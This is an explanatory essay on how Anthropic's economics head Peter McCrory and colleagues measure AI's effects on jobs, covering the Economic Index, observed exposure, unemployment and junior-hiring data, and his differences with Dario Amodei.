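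The June edition also blurs the boundary between automation and augmentation. Its example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the original definitions, this looks like task iteration, a form of augmentation. If the classifier now treats such requests as feedback loops, automation shares from the June data would be higher than under the earlier method.

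A sample of chats misses some of the work done with AI, and Anthropic itself is an extreme example. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as its employees. McCrory is one of the paper's four authors, and he also co-wrote Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), an interview study from November. Neither paper is part of the Index. The June edition of the Index appears to be the latest, since in mid-November Anthropic still gave 26 June 2026 as the date of the last update.

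## What McCrory says the pattern means for workers

In public statements in 2026, McCrory has said that AI so far makes skilled workers more productive and has not raised unemployment. He also sees signs that employers are hiring fewer young people for the jobs AI affects most.

In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, which covered the January 2026 report, McCrory said Claude can put together a broad overview of research in minutes, but the overview's value depends on whether the user is expert enough to judge it. He also said Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight "that much more valuable".

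He gave an example from his own job in a mid-March interview with Fortune, which Allwork.Space also published as *Anthropic’s Top Economist Explains What AI’s Rapid Skills Growth Means* (2026). He divides his work into asking the right question, carrying out the analysis and evaluating the result, and Claude increasingly does the analysis. When it analysed survey data for him, it sometimes made mistakes, and he knew enough to see that it had estimated the wrong model and to send it back.

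The Index would probably count that exchange as a feedback loop, and so as automation, even though it depended on his expertise. Using AI this way suits established economists better than aspiring ones. A senior economist might once have given the same analysis to a research assistant, who would have learned to spot such errors by making them.

McCrory advised students to be adaptable, try the tools and keep learning difficult things, because hard study builds "cognitive endurance" that carries over to other fields. This resembles the more hopeful case in the September 2025 report, in which workers who adapt well gain from AI. The advice helps less if there are fewer entry-level jobs in which to adapt. He discussed the same research with Kimberly Adams on 16 April, in Marketplace's *Anthropic’s head of economics answers our questions about AI* (2026).

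### Observed exposure and unemployment

The Fortune interview was about *Labor market impacts of AI*, a paper by Massenkoff and McCrory that Anthropic published in March 2026. The paper introduced observed exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work already appears in Claude usage. A task counts only if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. The researchers then average the tasks, weighting each by its share of the job's time.

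Suppose people in an occupation spend half their time on a task that Claude users automate and 30% on a task that users do together with Claude. The rest of the job does not appear in the data. Automated tasks count in full and collaborative tasks count half, so the occupation's observed exposure is 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%. If users began to automate the second task as well, exposure would rise to 80%, even though they would be using Claude for the same tasks. The weighting reflects a judgement that automated use is more likely to affect jobs, and it makes the measure depend partly on how the classifier labels conversations.

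Observed exposure was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and was 67% for data entry workers. For computing and mathematical occupations as a group it was 33%, but would be 94% if people used AI for everything it could theoretically speed up. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure.

Massenkoff and McCrory then used the US government's Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers with no exposure. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

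They estimate that their method could detect a relative increase of about one percentage point. It would therefore detect a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed workers, from 3% to 6%, but could miss the start of a smaller change. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, found a similar result using a different measure of exposure. Unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

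### Fewer starts for young workers

Unemployment figures can miss people who are looking for a first job. A graduate who never finds work as a programmer has no previous occupation to report, and may go back to university instead of appearing as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs.

In occupations with no exposure, about 2% of young workers started a job each month, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022, a result the paper calls "just barely statistically significant". Workers over 25 showed no such drop. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs or found different ones, and surveys record job changes imperfectly.

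Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had already studied the same age group in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), using records from the payroll company ADP. Massenkoff and McCrory cite their result as a 6–16% fall in employment in exposed occupations, mostly because employers hired fewer people, not because more people left. This figure covers everyone in a job, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14%, which covers only new starts.

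Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Index to separate occupations where people mainly automate work from those where they mainly augment it. The declines were concentrated in the first group. This is some evidence that the split can predict employment, though the labels describe conversations with Claude, not employers' decisions.

Young people's prospects may also have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) notes that seasonal hiring of teenagers has slowed, even in sectors that AI barely affects. The steady rate of job starts in unexposed occupations suggests that a general slowdown is not the whole explanation. But other changes, such as higher interest rates, may have hurt office and software jobs more than kitchen and bar jobs.

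### What people who delegate more expect

The June 2026 edition of the Index included a survey of how users expect AI to affect their work. Anthropic matched about 9,700 responses with a sample of up to 20 recent sessions from each person. Respondents with a larger share of automated sessions thought AI could do more of their work, now and in a year. They were also more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and other aspects of work. The difference was largest for pay and the ability to find a new job.

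Respondents worried more about junior colleagues' jobs than their own. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. The two expectations can have the same cause. A senior engineer who can now build a feature without help has good reason to expect a raise and to worry about the junior engineer who used to help.

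Anthropic acknowledges that the sample does not represent workers in general. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. The researchers left out people with fewer than five sessions, and users chose whether to answer. Someone who had lost work to AI and given up on Claude would have been unlikely to take part.

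Enthusiasm could also explain the link between delegation and optimism, because people who like AI may both hand over more work and expect more from it. The result hardly changed when the researchers accounted for how long each person had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm, since some people sign up early at their employer's request. Most respondents (57%) felt that AI had made their skills more valuable, but this was also their own assessment, and Anthropic does not rule out that some skills are eroding.

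### The July essay

In July 2026 McCrory published a long essay on X about why AI had not raised US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* that he pointed to an unemployment rate of 4.2% in June and to roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. He had also updated the March comparison with newer data and again found no relative deterioration among workers in occupations where people use Claude to automate many tasks. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, at least not because of AI.

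He explained this partly by the uneven abilities of the models, which he called "stubbornly jagged". Claude has not taken over all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, so even in exposed jobs people still have work that the model does not do. This gives workers only limited protection. If Claude did four-fifths of the tasks in an office of ten people, the occupation would survive, but the office might need only a few of those people unless demand for its work grew.

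Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes another part of McCrory's argument, that after six months of using Claude, people are more likely to treat it as a "thought partner" and have more success with it. McCrory reasons that experience would not make this difference if AI were good enough on its own. He is more confident here than in the March edition of the Index, which he co-wrote and which included the caveat that early users might have been different from the start, or that disappointed users might have left.

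He also argued that people with more expertise succeed more often and recover better from Claude's mistakes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) had found something similar in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise.

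Experts in that study therefore delegated more per instruction while their knowledge remained valuable. Their sessions could count as highly automated under the Index's definition and still be augmentation in the economic sense, meaning that the technology complements the worker. A high automation share is thus less alarming for experts, but this does not show what happens to the people who would otherwise have carried out the instructions.

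McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young workers had weakened in roles exposed to AI, but he thought it was difficult to separate AI's effect from those of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter monetary policy and remote work.

### The disagreement with Dario Amodei

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made much more pessimistic forecasts, which Lichtenberg cites alongside the essay. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was more hopeful and suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand until it fills people's time and makes them ten times as productive. A month later he said that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology"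 and called for government responses such as wage insurance and universal basic income.

Much of the apparent conflict between McCrory and Amodei comes from the different periods they are discussing. McCrory's data ends in mid-2026 and his forecast in mid-2027, but Amodei's five-year prediction runs until May 2030. Lichtenberg thinks the data undermines the size and timing of Amodei's original prediction, but so far the data counts only against the fastest version, in which unemployment would already have begun to rise.

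McCrory and Amodei differ more directly over what kind of technology AI is. If AI were already a general substitute for labour, unemployment should have risen first among the workers most exposed to it, and McCrory finds no sign of that. But Amodei's claim is mostly about what more capable models will do. Anthropic also says in a policy paper that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" if its capabilities continue to advance.

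McCrory's explanation for the calm in the labour market is another reason not to assume it will last. At a Harvard forum on 23 September, he said that diffusion is slow and that general-purpose technologies of the twentieth century may have taken about 50 years to spread through the economy, although AI is spreading much faster. Zhao Ying (2026) published his remarks in Chinese translation on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. If employers have yet to reorganise around AI, low unemployment today is weak evidence of what will happen once they do.

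He does not rule out a much larger disruption. In the July essay he accepted that growth could accelerate dramatically if AI began to automate innovation, though he thought tasks that are hard to automate might limit the speed. Zhao quotes him as saying that, in an extreme case, labour's share of income could fall by about 15 percentage points from 60%. He and Amodei can therefore agree about the risk but disagree about how soon it is likely to matter.

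### Junior hiring at Anthropic and its customers

In the October 2026 study, Wilmers and colleagues, including McCrory, took a more detailed look at Anthropic, which had already reorganised. They found that juniors made up a smaller share of its technical hires as its use of agents grew. According to figures quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. In an April survey of Anthropic's managers, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

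Anthropic had tripled in size within a year, and its technical hiring was still growing. If technical hiring had also tripled, a 9% share would be as many juniors as 27% was before. The shares alone therefore show a change in whom Anthropic prefers to hire, but not how many junior jobs disappeared.

Output per person also rose as employees adopted new AI tools, and engineers submitted code five times as often as they had six months earlier. Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code is not necessarily better code and that "tool adoption is not random." An engineer might, for example, take up a new tool at the start of a busy project, when they would have written more code anyway.

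People now struggle to keep up with what the agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents grew from 10% to 22%. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

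The shortage of attention might also help explain the fall in junior hiring. New employees and agents both need experienced colleagues to check their work. If they compete for those colleagues' time, human oversight can become more valuable, as McCrory says, while companies hire fewer of the people who would learn to provide it.

Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic "could be a leading indicator" for the wider economy. But its staff are unusual because they write a lot of software, get new models early and work for the company that sells them. Anthropic acknowledged this "privileged position" in an earlier study of its engineers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays doubts that researchers expressed to the Guardian about the motives and framing of the October study, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing.

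Rapid growth also makes Anthropic a poor guide to what happens at other companies. Anthropic moved a product design team from writing website copy to writing prompts and tests for Claude. A company with flat sales would have fewer jobs to move people into, so the same gain in productivity could lead to redundancies.

The interview study McCrory co-wrote in November covers a wider range of employers, with 66 interviews at 58 US companies. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed.

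One company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. The Index might well class those executives' conversations as augmentation, although the company hires no junior analyst as a result. Neely adds that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries.

All 58 companies use Claude, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose them for variety, not as a representative sample. The two-thirds figure therefore doesn't estimate the share among American employers as a whole. But if many companies do cut hiring without dismissing anyone, the effect would show up only slowly in the unemployment comparison in McCrory's July essay.

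### Can a company steer AI towards augmentation?

At the Harvard forum, the economist Jason Furman asked McCrory whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory answered that it would be both, because it would augment Furman's work and displace the assistant. The Harvard Crimson reports that he called this the "uneven incidence" of AI's effects. He also expects AI to widen inequality between workers, since the people adopting it tend to be better paid and more skilled.

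McCrory said his team wants to find out whether Anthropic can "operationalize directed technical change". Directed technical change is the idea that people can steer innovation towards technologies that complement workers instead of displacing them. In March, he had told Fortune that economists are not just trying to predict the effects of AI, because "we also have a choice in the matter".

Anthropic's job advert for a *Research Economist, Economic Research* on his team gives some idea of what this could involve. The person hired would build tools for evaluating the economic consequences of the company's decisions about computing power, products and pricing. Anthropic might, for instance, test whether a feature that prompts users to review a plan before Claude carries it out changes how much they delegate.

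More collaboration in the product would not necessarily protect anyone's job. To steer the technology in workers' favour, Anthropic would have to learn which uses create work for other people and which remove it, and then might have to give up some revenue to promote the first kind. McCrory said he wants to help the company understand such trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest. He told the forum, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not" to direct the technology in this way.
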